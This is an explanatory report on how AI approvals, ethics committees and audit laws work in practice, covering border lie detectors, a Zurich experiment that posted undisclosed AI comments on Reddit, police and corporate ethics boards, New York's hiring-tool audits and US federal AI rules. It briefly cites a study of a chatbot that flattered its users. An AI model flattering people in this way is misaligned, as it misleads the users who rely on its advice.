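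Benjamin Edelman suggests that a certifier can keep selling companies a seal that means little, relying on the reputation of its early members, because some customers are naive and others learn slowly. None of TRUSTe's 28 certified sites in January 1998 were untrustworthy by his measure, but 3.4% of its 1,554 sites in January 2006 were. He had to judge the earlier members by their later conduct, which makes the trend less certain. AI buyers may learn slowly too, because the complexity of AI systems often hides their reliability, safety and fairness from users, as *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) points out.

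### When approval wears off or makes people more careful

In the bacteria-detection experiment that OwnYourAI summarizes, participants who had not yet used the system trusted it more and were less vigilant if it was certified. After they had used it, their trust depended mainly on how reliable it had been, and the certificate no longer had a direct effect. An unreliable system disappointed participants more if it was certified, and that disappointment lowered their trust. The certificate also helped them accept correct advice from an unreliable system, so it was not purely misleading.

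This correction requires people to see the errors. Someone who checks a computer's answer about bacteria may soon find that it was wrong, but a shopper who walks past a police camera and is never stopped learns nothing about its accuracy.

De Almeida and colleagues found that people who saw a system with a certification label trusted an unlabelled one less. This effect could encourage developers to have their systems assessed, but it could also hurt a small company that has a good system and cannot afford the certificate.

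*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warning labels on a chatbot that flattered its users, with 2,610 participants. Telling participants about the flattery slightly lowered their moral trust in the chatbot (by 0.18 standard deviations) and their likelihood of returning to it (by 0.15). The labels did little to reduce the influence of its advice. A note on an AI certificate saying that nobody assessed the purpose might likewise change people's opinion of the certificate without changing what they do.

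These experiments did not tell participants that a certifier had a conflict of interest, such as taking fees from the developer. Wischnewski and colleagues found that a seal works better on people who trust its issuer, which suggests that knowing about a conflict would matter. But TRUSTe charged the companies it certified, and hundreds still considered its seal worth buying.

### The missing experiment

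None of these experiments varied both whether a system had approval and whether people objected to its purpose, which is the comparison needed to test the claim that approval legitimizes contested uses. *Designing for trust*, by Leidorf-Tidå and König, used a conjoint experiment to study citizens' support for ways of regulating AI. In a conjoint experiment, people judge descriptions whose features researchers vary independently, so researchers could use the same method to vary both a system's approval and its use.

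Participants could read about software that detects stress in a person's voice. Its error rate would be the same in every version, but its use would differ. In one version, it would help trainee pilots practise staying calm. In another, it would alert doctors to pain in patients who cannot describe it, a use with high stakes but probably little dispute. In the third, it would help border guards decide which asylum seekers to disbelieve. A pilot survey would check that many people object to the third use even if the software works.

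Each participant would also read one of four statements about approval:

- nothing about any review
- an independent laboratory approved the software's accuracy
- the laboratory approved its accuracy but did not consider whether the use was right
- a public committee considered the use itself and approved it.

All participants would see the same test results, so the laboratory's approval would add no information about accuracy. Researchers would ask them separately whether the software works, whether the organisation should be allowed to use it, and whether anyone had checked that the use was right. They would also offer participants a real petition to sign, to see whether opinions carried over into action. Comparing the groups would show how much approval changed acceptance of each use.

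The critics would be right about public opinion if the laboratory's approval made people more willing to allow the border use. If the added sentence about scope removed the effect, people had been reading too much into the approval, and regulators could easily correct this by including such a sentence. If approval increased acceptance of the medical use but not the border use, people would be separating the two questions without being told to. To test Skitka's finding, researchers could record participants' moral objections a few weeks earlier and see whether approval changes acceptance only among those without firm views.

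Such an experiment would need about 9,400 people, because each of the 12 combinations needs a group of about 780 to give the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the legitimation effects for two uses. The third experiment by de Almeida and colleagues had 846 people in four groups. In a second stage, researchers could tell some participants that the developer had paid the laboratory, or that the software had since failed. Researchers should also run a version with judges and procurement officials, because an approval could influence a court ruling or a purchase even if it left public opinion unchanged.

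## Case reports: contested AI projects before ethics committees

Some contested AI projects have left a record of what an ethics committee decided and what people later did with that decision. Five of the best documented cases come from the EU, Switzerland, England and the United States. They are not a representative sample. A lawsuit, a group of angry forum moderators and a mass resignation brought three to wide attention, and outsiders know about the other two mainly because the people running the committees published their work. A committee that quietly stopped a harmful system, or quietly approved one, would probably not be on this list.

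### A lie detector for travellers to the EU

Horizon 2020, then the EU's research programme, paid €4.5 million for iBorderCtrl, a project that ran from 2016 to 2019. Travellers from outside the EU would answer questions from an animated border guard by webcam at home, while software analysed their faces for small movements that supposedly indicate lying. A human guard at the border would see the resulting score and could send high-scoring travellers for further checks.

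Researchers at Manchester Metropolitan University built and tested the lie detector with 32 people who played honest or dishonest travellers, according to *The politics of deceptive borders* (Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, 2019). The dishonest travellers received a false identity and packed a forbidden item, such as soap powder standing in for drugs. The developers reported 73.66% accuracy in detecting deception and 75.55% in detecting truthfulness.

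Those figures would make the system nearly useless for screening whole populations, because most travellers are honest. Suppose 10,000 people take the test and 100 of them lie. The software would catch about 74 liars and wrongly flag about 2,420 honest people, so only 3% of those flagged would be lying. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik reached a similar conclusion in their own statistical analysis and also doubted that lies acted out in a laboratory resemble real ones at a border.

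A reporter for The Intercept took the lie detector test before crossing from Serbia into Hungary. According to The Intercept's *We Tested Europe's New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019), she answered truthfully, but the system judged four of her 16 answers false. She learned this only by filing a data access request. The European Commission (2020, *Parliamentary question*) later told the European Parliament that, according to the project, only the project's own staff had taken part in the trials, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the reporter's test.

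### An ethics review that outsiders could not read

Proposals selected for Horizon funding must pass an ethics review, and few are refused, including in border security. AlgorithmWatch's *No Access to Border Tech* found that one proposal was rejected on ethical grounds among all the border security proposals submitted to Horizon 2020 and its successor, Horizon Europe. Reviewers rejected it for its potential military use, although they had cleared other projects that named military bodies as future users.

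The timing of the ethics review makes it difficult to ask whether a lie detector should exist. The Commission consults governments and others on which topics to fund, invites proposals on those topics, and picks the best. Ethics experts come in after that. A writer for about:intel points out that nobody reviews the ethics of the topics themselves, so experts may first see a legally questionable idea when funding is too far advanced to reject it. The writer suggests reviewing the topics before the Commission publishes them.

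When experts review a project, they mostly look at how the partners will treat volunteers and their data. Chiusi (2024), in *Automating EU Borders, Broken Checks and Balances*, quotes researchers who had worked with the Horizon 2020 guidelines and found little guidance in them on the final product. The iBorderCtrl team reasoned the same way on its website. It accepted that lie detection would affect travellers' fundamental rights, but argued that problems of discrimination and human dignity "cannot occur" because the test was voluntary. That may have been true of the trial, but it could not be true of the use people objected to, which was a border check that travellers have to pass.

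The Commission has never released the experts' evaluation, so nobody outside the process can tell whether they raised this. Patrick Breyer, the German member of the European Parliament who sued for the documents, writes in *iBorderCtrl* that the Commission has nevertheless used the evaluation to defend the project. When Bacchi (2021), in *High-tech lie detector used at Europe borders face scrutiny*, put critics' concerns to the Commission, it replied that a specific evaluation checks all EU-funded proposals against ethical rules. Courthouse News reported that the developers also told critics an ethics adviser was involved. The EU General Court's *EuG Sitzungsbericht* (2021), a summary prepared for the hearing, lists the adviser's first report among the documents withheld in full.

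The scientific review had a similar problem. Patrick Breyer quotes the Commission as saying in 2019 that a technical review had confirmed the project's scientific assumptions. But he also reports that the agency managing the grant admitted in court that it had not examined whether the subject and methods were scientifically valid. Someone else may have done the technical review, but nobody can check that either.

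### What the courts decided about the ethics reports

Breyer sued the agency in March 2019, and in December 2021 the EU's General Court ruled partly in his favor. According to EU Reporter (2021), the agency had to publish the general discussion of the ethics and legality of automated lie detection. It could withhold the adviser's examination of iBorderCtrl's own publicly funded technology, including the risks of stigma and false positives, to protect the partners' commercial interests.

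Breyer appealed and lost in September 2023. The Court of Justice corrected part of the lower court's reasoning but found that the ruling stood without it. The General Court had relied on the project partners' obligation to respect fundamental rights. According to DEBANDT's *Breyer Case*, a law firm's summary, the Court of Justice held that such an obligation creates no presumption that the partners actually respected those rights, and cannot justify withholding documents that would let people check. Edelman found American judges doing the reverse, treating an employer's policies as evidence of compliance.

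The documents he did obtain weaken the Commission's main answer to critics, that iBorderCtrl was only research. In the project's communication plan, the partners accepted that border agencies would need a new law before using the technology, and proposed approaching members of parliament, the Commission and border authorities to encourage one. The plan shows them preparing for a use that the review of their research did not have to judge. Breyer argues in *Breyer's lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research* that everyone involved knew the technology would be illegal and unethical to use, but this is a campaigner's reading of heavily redacted papers and is weaker evidence than the plan itself.

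No EU border adopted the lie detector after the project ended. The ethics review does not appear to have caused this. Journalists, academics and Breyer had made the project notorious, and Statewatch's *Research ethics in Horizon Europe* cited the project's ethics clearance as a reason to doubt the whole screening system.

### Ethics experts on their own role

In *Putting critique to work* (2019), Matthias Leese, Kristoffer Lidén and Blagovesta Nikolova draw on their experience as ethics experts inside EU security projects. They warn that political ambitions, commercial interests and the demands of security agencies can turn ethics work into "a legitimizing function of mere 'ethics approval'". In a shorter piece, *A Fool's Errand?* (2019), they add that experts can legitimize a project simply by taking part, even if they change nothing.

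They were not writing about iBorderCtrl, and three people's experience cannot establish how often this happens. But they are describing their own work, and they have little to gain from admitting that it may have lent credibility to projects they had doubts about. They also take seriously the risk that if an ethicist refuses to join a project, nobody on it may ask awkward questions at all. They call the choice between joining and refusing a "dirty hands" dilemma, and point out that partners usually bring any question about values, including how they define a threat, to the ethics expert first.

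They therefore propose conditions that a project should meet so that ethicists can criticize it from within. The obstacles they describe are unequal power, poor communication, conflicting interests and mistaken expectations. To overcome these, an ethicist would probably need enough standing to change the design, and partners would have to expect objections to the project's aim as well as help with consent forms. The iBorderCtrl case suggests adding a right to publish. Without it, the partners could tell the public that an ethicist was involved while keeping the ethicist's objections secret.

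"Responsible research and innovation" is a framework meant to involve society in developing new technology. Klimburg-Witjes and Huettenrauch (2021) note in *Contextualizing Security Innovation* that critics see it as an industry-driven attempt to gain legitimacy.

### A second project on the same idea

While iBorderCtrl was still running, the EU funded TRESSPASS, a project on risk-based border checks that received nearly €8 million between 2018 and 2021. It came to wide attention only in June 2026, when Dutch journalists investigated it. NL Times' *Dutch researchers tested AI lie detection for EU border checks* (2026) reports that the research institute TNO and the company VicarVision developed a tool that recorded the posture, head movements and facial expressions of people in border interviews. To find out which behaviours went with lying, they used a card game in which some players bluffed.

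TNO says the tool was not a lie detector, because a trained guard would interpret the behaviour. Bruno Verschuere, a forensic psychologist at the University of Amsterdam, replied that a test that uses signals to tell truth from lies is a lie detector. He added that hundreds of studies have found only a very weak link between lying and non-verbal behaviour.

In its long defence of the project, *Technologische ondersteuning van interviews in TRESSPASS*, TNO openly describes what the research left out. TNO used the tool only on volunteers, to avoid ethical and legal risks. It studied whether border guards would find such a tool valuable, and the guards in two trials did, but it did not study how well the guards detected lies. The project partly accepted the risk of misuse and partly passed it on to policymakers by describing it in reports. The partners also reasoned that the AI Act might not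 restrict such tools in border checks that protect national security, because the Act exempts that field.

There is a good case for allowing research of this kind. TNO argues that a government needs its own knowledge to judge the products that others try to sell it. Magnus Brunner, the EU commissioner for migration, said in August 2026 that "funding research does not imply their deployment" and that the work had improved understanding of the technology's limits (Bonini, 2026, *EU‑funded lie‑detectors for migrants make their debut*). VicarVision decided not to sell its software for lie detection and changed its terms to forbid that use.

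Research and use are less separate than Brunner's answer suggests. AlgorithmWatch found that Greece had used surveillance results from another EU border project, and that components from two other projects had ended up in working border systems.

### AI-written comments on Reddit

Reviewers at the University of Zurich noticed the problem with a project but could not make the researchers fix it. From November 2024, researchers there posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it, to find out how persuasive language models are outside the laboratory. Over four months they posted more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that AI had written them, which broke the forum's rules. The model posed as, among others, a male rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies,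 a second model first guessed the other person's age, gender, ethnicity and politics from their old posts.

An ethics committee in the university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences considered the plan in April 2024. The university later said that the committee had called the study exceptionally challenging and had advised the researchers to justify the approach better, inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. But the committee's assessments were recommendations, and responsibility for the study stayed with the researchers. The researchers did not tell users beforehand, and they broke the forum's rule on AI.

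When the researchers told the moderators about the experiment afterwards, they cited the committee's approval and its reference number. The moderators made the experiment public on 26 April 2025. They also complained that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without going back to the committee. The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but said the subject was important enough to justify it. They said they had checked each comment for harm before posting it, and argued that people with worse motives could already do the same thing in secret.

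The university at first supported publication. It gave the lead researcher a formal warning but told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate. Then Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal demands. The researchers decided not to publish, and the university said its committee would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities first.

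This committee saw the main objections a year before the public did. A veto would have let it stop the experiment by insisting that the researchers follow the forum's rules, which ruled out undisclosed AI comments. Because it had no veto, the researchers could quote its approval number and leave out its advice. The approval did not persuade the moderators or Reddit. It may have had more influence inside the university, whose first response closely resembled the researchers' defence.

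### A police committee that publishes its advice

The West Midlands Police committee in England can also only advise, but it publishes its papers and minutes, so anyone can compare its advice with what the police later do. The force and the region's elected police and crime commissioner set it up in 2019 to examine projects from the force's data analysis laboratory. Its members come from outside the force and include specialists in law, technology and ethics. They can recommend that the chief constable, who makes the final decision, approve a project, approve it with minor or major changes, or reject it, and they can ask for more information first.

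Marion Oswald, a legal scholar who chaired the committee, described its work in *A three-pillar approach to achieving trustworthy and accountable use of AI and emerging technology in policing in England and Wales* (2022). The committee approved some proposals, often with conditions, sent others back with questions and rejected a few. Many of its questions concerned use as much as accuracy. Members asked, for instance, what officers would do with a prediction and whether stop-and-search records would carry past bias into a model. Oswald had inside knowledge but also a stake in the committee's reputation. Other people can check her account against the published minutes.

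The best-known rejection was of a tool called Most Serious Violence, which the Home Office had funded as part of a national policing project led by West Midlands Police. The tool was meant to predict which people already known to the police would commit their first serious offence with a knife or gun within two years. In August 2020 Matt Burgess reported in Wired that the developers had found a coding error. They had claimed an accuracy of up to 75%, but it fell below 20% after they corrected the error. The committee unanimously rejected the proposal to continue the project in its existing form, and the police never used the tool operationally.

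Members had also worried about bias against ethnic minorities and about what the police would do to someone who had not yet committed a violent crime. But because the tool's accuracy was so low, they could reject it without deciding whether an accurate version would be acceptable. Only a proposal that works well and still troubles people would test whether the committee and the chief constable would reject a tool for its purpose alone.

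### Axon's board and the return of face recognition

Axon, the American company that makes Taser weapons and many of the body cameras police wear, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. Its members included academics, civil liberties advocates and people with experience in policing. The board published reports and could question whether a product should exist, but Axon made the final decisions.

In its first report, in June 2019, the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras because the technology was "not currently reliable enough to ethically justify its use." It added that no police force should adopt face recognition without an open and democratic process. Axon announced the same day that it would not sell the feature for now. This is one of the clearest examples of a company giving up a profitable product on an ethics committee's advice, though Axon also gained good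 publicity from it.

In 2022 Axon asked its ethics board about a small trial in which police would use a drone armed with a Taser. The board voted eight to four against it. A few weeks later, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, then announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings, a much broader plan than the one the board had rejected. Nine members, most of the board, resigned, including Miles Brundage, later lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. Smith put the project on hold within days.

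Axon's ethics board had some influence while it advised in private, but it had more when its members publicly resigned. Resigning is a powerful way for members of a committee without a veto to refuse, because it withdraws whatever credibility they had lent the company, but they can do it only once. Axon replaced the board with a new advisory council, so the people who had opposed its plans no longer reviewed them.

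In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, had begun testing Axon body cameras that compared faces with a watchlist of about 7,000 people. Smith described the test as early field research and said the technology had improved. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had been a leading member of the old board, objected that the company was going ahead without enough public debate or outside scrutiny. Both men could appeal to the 2019 report, Smith by arguing that the accuracy problem was going away and Friedman by arguing that the democratic process had not happened. A refusal based on "not currently reliable enough" is likely to stop applying when the product improves, so a committee that also objects to the use needs to say so separately and prominently.

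### Stanford makes funding depend on considering harm to society

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review examines long-range effects of research that the Common Rule tells ethics boards not to consider. Michael Bernstein, Margaret Levi and colleagues described its first year in *Ethics and society review* (2021). Researchers who apply for certain grants have to write a short statement about the harms their project could cause to society and how they will reduce those harms. A panel of academics from several fields reads the statement and can ask for a discussion or changes. The university does not release the money until the panel has finished its review.

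The Stanford reviewers read 41 AI proposals that year. They asked the teams behind 10 of the 35 smaller ones for further work, some more than once, and turned none down. In a survey, 58% of the researchers who responded said the process had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again.

That is encouraging, but Bernstein and his colleagues designed the process they were assessing, and people who have just received a grant may feel kindly towards the reviewers. Writing a statement of harms can also become routine after a few years.

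The process gives reviewers a good deal of leverage while researchers can still change their plans. It works less well when people dispute a project's purpose. A team proposing to detect lies from faces could satisfy the panel by promising to collect data from more ethnic groups and warning against using the results at borders, without anyone deciding whether to build the detector. The panel could refuse to recommend funding, but in its first year it eventually recommended every project. A refused team could also look for money elsewhere, much as companies can take a rejected trial to another board.

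### Binding power, publicity and the question of purpose

| Reviewers | Power | What the public could see | Could they ask "should this exist?" | Outcome | Approval cited in defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ethics experts, iBorderCtrl | Could refuse or set conditions for funding | Almost nothing about this project | Only after the Commission had chosen the topic | Funded, tested, never adopted | Yes, by the Commission |
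| Zurich faculty committee | Advice only | Nothing until the moderators complained | Yes, it asked for a better justification | Experiment went ahead; no publication | Yes, by the researchers |
| West Midlands Police committee | Advice only | Papers and minutes | Yes | Violence tool dropped | No, because the committee rejected it |
| Axon's board | Advice only | Reports and resignations | Yes | Face recognition delayed, drone put on hold | No, though Axon publicized following the 2019 advice |
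| Stanford's panel | Money waits for its agreement | A published study, not each decision | Partly, with a focus on reducing harm | All 41 proposals went ahead | No known case |

The committees with the most freedom to question a project's purpose could only give advice, while the two that controlled money mostly looked for ways to let projects continue. This may be because an organisation risks little by letting advisers ask anything, and reviewers who can deny colleagues a grant have reason to approve a project with conditions rather than refuse it. Five cases cannot prove this, and in Ceci's experiment, university boards were willing to refuse politically sensitive proposals.

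Publishing their advice partly made up for the committees' lack of power. The West Midlands and Axon committees, the two whose advice changed what an organisation did, had both published it in writing. In Zurich the advice became public only after the researchers had ignored it. Publicity also limits how an approval can be used afterwards. The Commission could cite an ethics evaluation of iBorderCtrl because nobody could look up its contents. If a police force claimed the West Midlands committee's support, journalists could check the claim against the minutes.

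Approval seems to have helped least when a project was already notorious. Neither the Commission's ethics evaluation nor Zurich's reference number calmed the critics. Any legitimizing effect would more likely appear earlier and among insiders, such as officials deciding whether to release a grant or a university deciding whether to defend its researchers. TRESSPASS went almost unnoticed for five years after it ended, and case reports are most likely to miss projects like it that never face a hostile public.

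## Compliance audits of AI assessment laws

Case reports mostly cover projects that caused a scandal. When a law requires an assessment, researchers can start from a list of organisations and check what each one did, including those nobody has complained about.

An AI assessment law can fail in three ways, which critics tend to conflate. An organisation may skip the assessment, complete it and then carry on exactly as planned, or use a good result to defend a system against objections that the assessment did not cover. These failures need different evidence. A missing document suggests that the assessment was skipped. To show that an assessment changed nothing, researchers have to know what the organisation would have done without it. To show the third failure, they need evidence that somebody used the result to defend the system against such objections.

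### What New York's bias audit computes

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Its Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers certain tools that score or screen candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses one must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor first works out the selection rate, the share of each group that the tool moves forward. Dividing a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group gives the impact ratio. If a tool selects 30 of 100 men and 18 of 100 women, the ratio for women is:

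0.18 / 0.30 = 0.6

US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Auditors calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women.

For tools that give each candidate a score, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a large difference among the highest scorers. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.05 / 0.15, or 0.33.

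The law sets no minimum ratio. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) explain in *Auditing Work* that an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.6 must publish the figure but may keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The audit does not have to cover age or disability, and it does not test whether the tool predicts who will do the job well. A tool that picked applicants at random would have ratios close to 1 but be useless to the employer. The audit also does not address whether software should judge job applicants at all.

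The city's rules also leave much of the audit method open. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors largely decide how to access the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers may leave out data from particular periods if they disclose this.

### Few audits, and no way to tell who needed one

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices in the autumn of 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit.

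Wright and colleagues do not claim that employers are evading the law en masse, although the lack of published audits makes it look that way. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. The city's rules define this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one of them would need an audit. Each employer makes this judgment itself, and outsiders cannot check it. An employer with no published audit may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this public ignorance "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

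The study therefore shows that audits are scarce, but not how many employers skipped a required one. Its sample was also mostly employers that recruit Cornell students, and the students could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

Employers and vendors were partly responsible for the narrow definition. Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts and concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. Edelman found that employers similarly helped to define compliance in employment law, but here they influenced the rule before it took effect.

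One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs because of the law. Carpenter describes the same effect in drug companies, which drop products before a regulator refuses them. This response produces no audit, so a low audit count could miss some real changes in conduct. But a single employer is very weak evidence of that.

The published audits probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are. Nearly all the published results were favourable, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected below 0.8. But auditors had told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer removed an audit that showed low ratios in two categories. The clients who declined to publish may have been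 acting rationally. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would help the person suing.

### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed a larger collection, all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months, and 53% of them contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is less flattering than the earlier count of nine low ratios in 386, but compatible with it, because an audit reports many ratios and a single low one puts it in the 53%.

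Local Law 144 did not require employers to do anything about those low ratios. Gerchick and colleagues did not track what the employers did next, so their study shows that an employer can lawfully change nothing after a bad audit, but not how often that happened.

The ratios are often unreliable. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 30 of 100 men and 27 of 100 women, a reassuring ratio of 0.9, but another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, it would have selected only 27 of 150 women, or 18%, and the ratio would fall to 0.6. If all 50 were women and the tool selected them, the ratio would be about 1.7.

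Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios they could test might be below 0.8. They accept that missing applicants are unlikely to come from a single group, and the figure fell to 28% when they assumed that those applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others. The rules also let auditors exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the earlier collection, employers omitted a fifth of the ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous applicants. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list demographic inclusiveness and data reliability among the law's problems, although they run a firm that sells software for complying with it.

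About one in six audit reports used test data instead of real applicants' records. In some audits, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores average out the same for every group, so the results would look good whatever the real tool did. Employers may also rely on data pooled from other companies, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants.

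Even so, some companies presented these audits as proof of fairness. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not say how many applicants were in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards, even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. This is direct evidence that companies used assessments to support claims beyond what the assessments had examined. Gerchick and colleagues did not test whether applicants, employers or judges believed those claims.

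A complete and honest audit could still miss disparities in particular kinds of job. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examines a public employment agency in Barcelona, where women made up 51.5% of registrants and 49.8% of hires. That gives an impact ratio of about 0.93, which an audit of New York's type would pass. But in shortlisting, the ratio was 0.786 for jobs with mid-range salaries and 0.758 for full-time jobs. New York's rules do not require a breakdown by salary or working hours.

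### How the city enforced the law

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mainly on complaints to enforce Local Law 144. The New York State Comptroller audited the first two years of enforcement and called the system "ineffective" in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city misrouted 75% of the auditors' test calls to its complaints line. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

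The city had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and how the company published the results. City officials had not used their own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help.

The 17 potential violations are stronger evidence of poor assessments than of missing ones, because all 32 companies had published something. The city took their names from lists that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) compiled. A company that published nothing would not have been on those lists, and the city received hardly any complaints, so it had little chance of finding such a company.

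The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why so few people complain, to look for violations on its own initiative, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but they report what the department agreed to do as well as what it refused.

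Other states have different rules. According to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), Illinois has prohibited employers since January 2026 from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, so a low ratio there can itself be evidence of a violation. Under a Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027, using an automated tool is no defence to a discrimination claim, but courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing. An audit based on random scores could therefore help an employer in court unless the judge examines how the auditor produced it.

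### Federal agencies and the duty to stop

US federal agencies face a stricter rule than New York's employers, because they must stop using certain AI systems that lack safeguards. The White House's Office of Management and Budget introduced this policy in March 2024 in memorandum M-24-10, which had separate categories for AI that affects people's rights and AI that affects their safety. The Trump administration replaced it with M-25-21 in April 2025. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explains that the new memorandum combines the two categories into one, "high-impact" AI. It keeps many of the same safeguards.

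Under M-25-21's minimum practices, an agency must test a high-impact system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it for harm and train the staff who use it. It must also provide a fail-safe, an appeals process and a way for users to give feedback. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or safely discontinue the system. An agency can waive a practice for a particular system if compliance would create "an unacceptable impediment" to critical operations, but Hunton's *OMB issues revised policies on AI use and procurement by federal agencies* notes that the agency must report the waiver publicly and justify it.

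For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done. Several agencies' records are fairly clear, but the answers do not provide a government-wide total of systems assessed, waived or stopped. The table also includes the July 2026 update from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which missed the deadline for publishing its changes.

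| Agency | High-impact uses | What its published records showed |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 90 in use | Safeguard entries filled in for all 90; four other uses retired or moved back to pre-deployment |
| Homeland Security | More than 50 at various stages | Most safeguard entries filled in by July; three uses retired, one returned to pilot and a few downgraded |
| State | Two, after one retirement | No information about an appeal process for either |
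| Labor | One | All practices reported as in place |
| NASA | One | Independent review and monitoring plans unfinished |
| Environmental Protection Agency | One in use | Some practices unfinished; another system downgraded |
| Energy | None of the two previously listed as in use | Both downgraded; one practice waived for a tool that was not high-impact |

The Energy Department's waiver was the only one that FedScoop described. A waiver requires a public justification, but agencies could avoid most of the requirements more easily by deciding that a system was not high-impact after all. That decision can be sensible. The two systems that the Energy Department reclassified this way were versions of Microsoft's Copilot, a general office assistant.

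The downgrades at DHS are harder to accept without an explanation. Under the earlier memorandum, DHS (2024) counted 39 AI uses that affected rights or safety. Of these, 29 were already deployed, and DHS said that 24 of the 29 met the minimum practices. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* reports that DHS first put 33% of its AI uses in the risky categories, then cut the share to about 20% after downgrading several immigration tools.

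*ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (FedScoop, 2026) reports that in January 2026 DHS listed 51 high-impact uses and another 46 that officials had exempted, although the policy presumed them to be high-impact. One of the exempted tools, ELITE, uses Palantir software to help immigration officers extract information from records such as warrants. DHS reasoned that ELITE's output was limited to address data and was not a "principal basis" for decisions about people. But an address can determine whose door officers knock on, even if an officer makes the final decision. New York's employers can use much the same argument as DHS about a tool that informs a decision without dominating it.

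By July 2026 some of the earlier records had disappeared. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that Customs and Border Protection downgraded a traveller identity tool without giving a reason and deleted the safeguard information it had already published. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence plate reader back to the pilot stage, where agencies can avoid most requirements, although the reader had been in operation since September 2025.

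ICE also retired two high-impact tools. One of them, Hurricane Score, had rated immigrants since 2019 on how likely they were to abscond. The deadline may have prompted the retirements, in which case an assessment rule stopped a contested use. But a Brookings Institution researcher who spoke to FedScoop guessed that the tool had not helped ICE as intended. The published records do not show which explanation is right.

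### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that ICE and Customs and Border Protection use in immigration enforcement. An agent photographs a person or captures their fingerprints, and the app compares the photo or prints with government records to identify the person. The DHS *AI Use Case Inventory* presents the app as a way to confirm identities in the field when agents have limited information.

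Agents began using the app in May 2025. FedScoop reported that in late January 2026, at least eight months later, ICE had still not completed the app's impact assessment or identified its potential impacts. ICE also had not finished its plans for monitoring harm to privacy and civil liberties, and it had no adequate fail-safe and no process for people to appeal a result.

This did not in itself breach the deadline in M-25-21, which was still more than two months away. The long transition let an agency introduce a new high-impact system and assess it afterwards. In April, FedScoop described the app as still in use and found that DHS had published no update. Outsiders could not tell whether ICE had finished the work, obtained a waiver or was ignoring the rule. DHS's July update filled in most of the missing safeguard information for its high-impact systems, though FedScoop's account of it does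 not mention Mobile Fortify.

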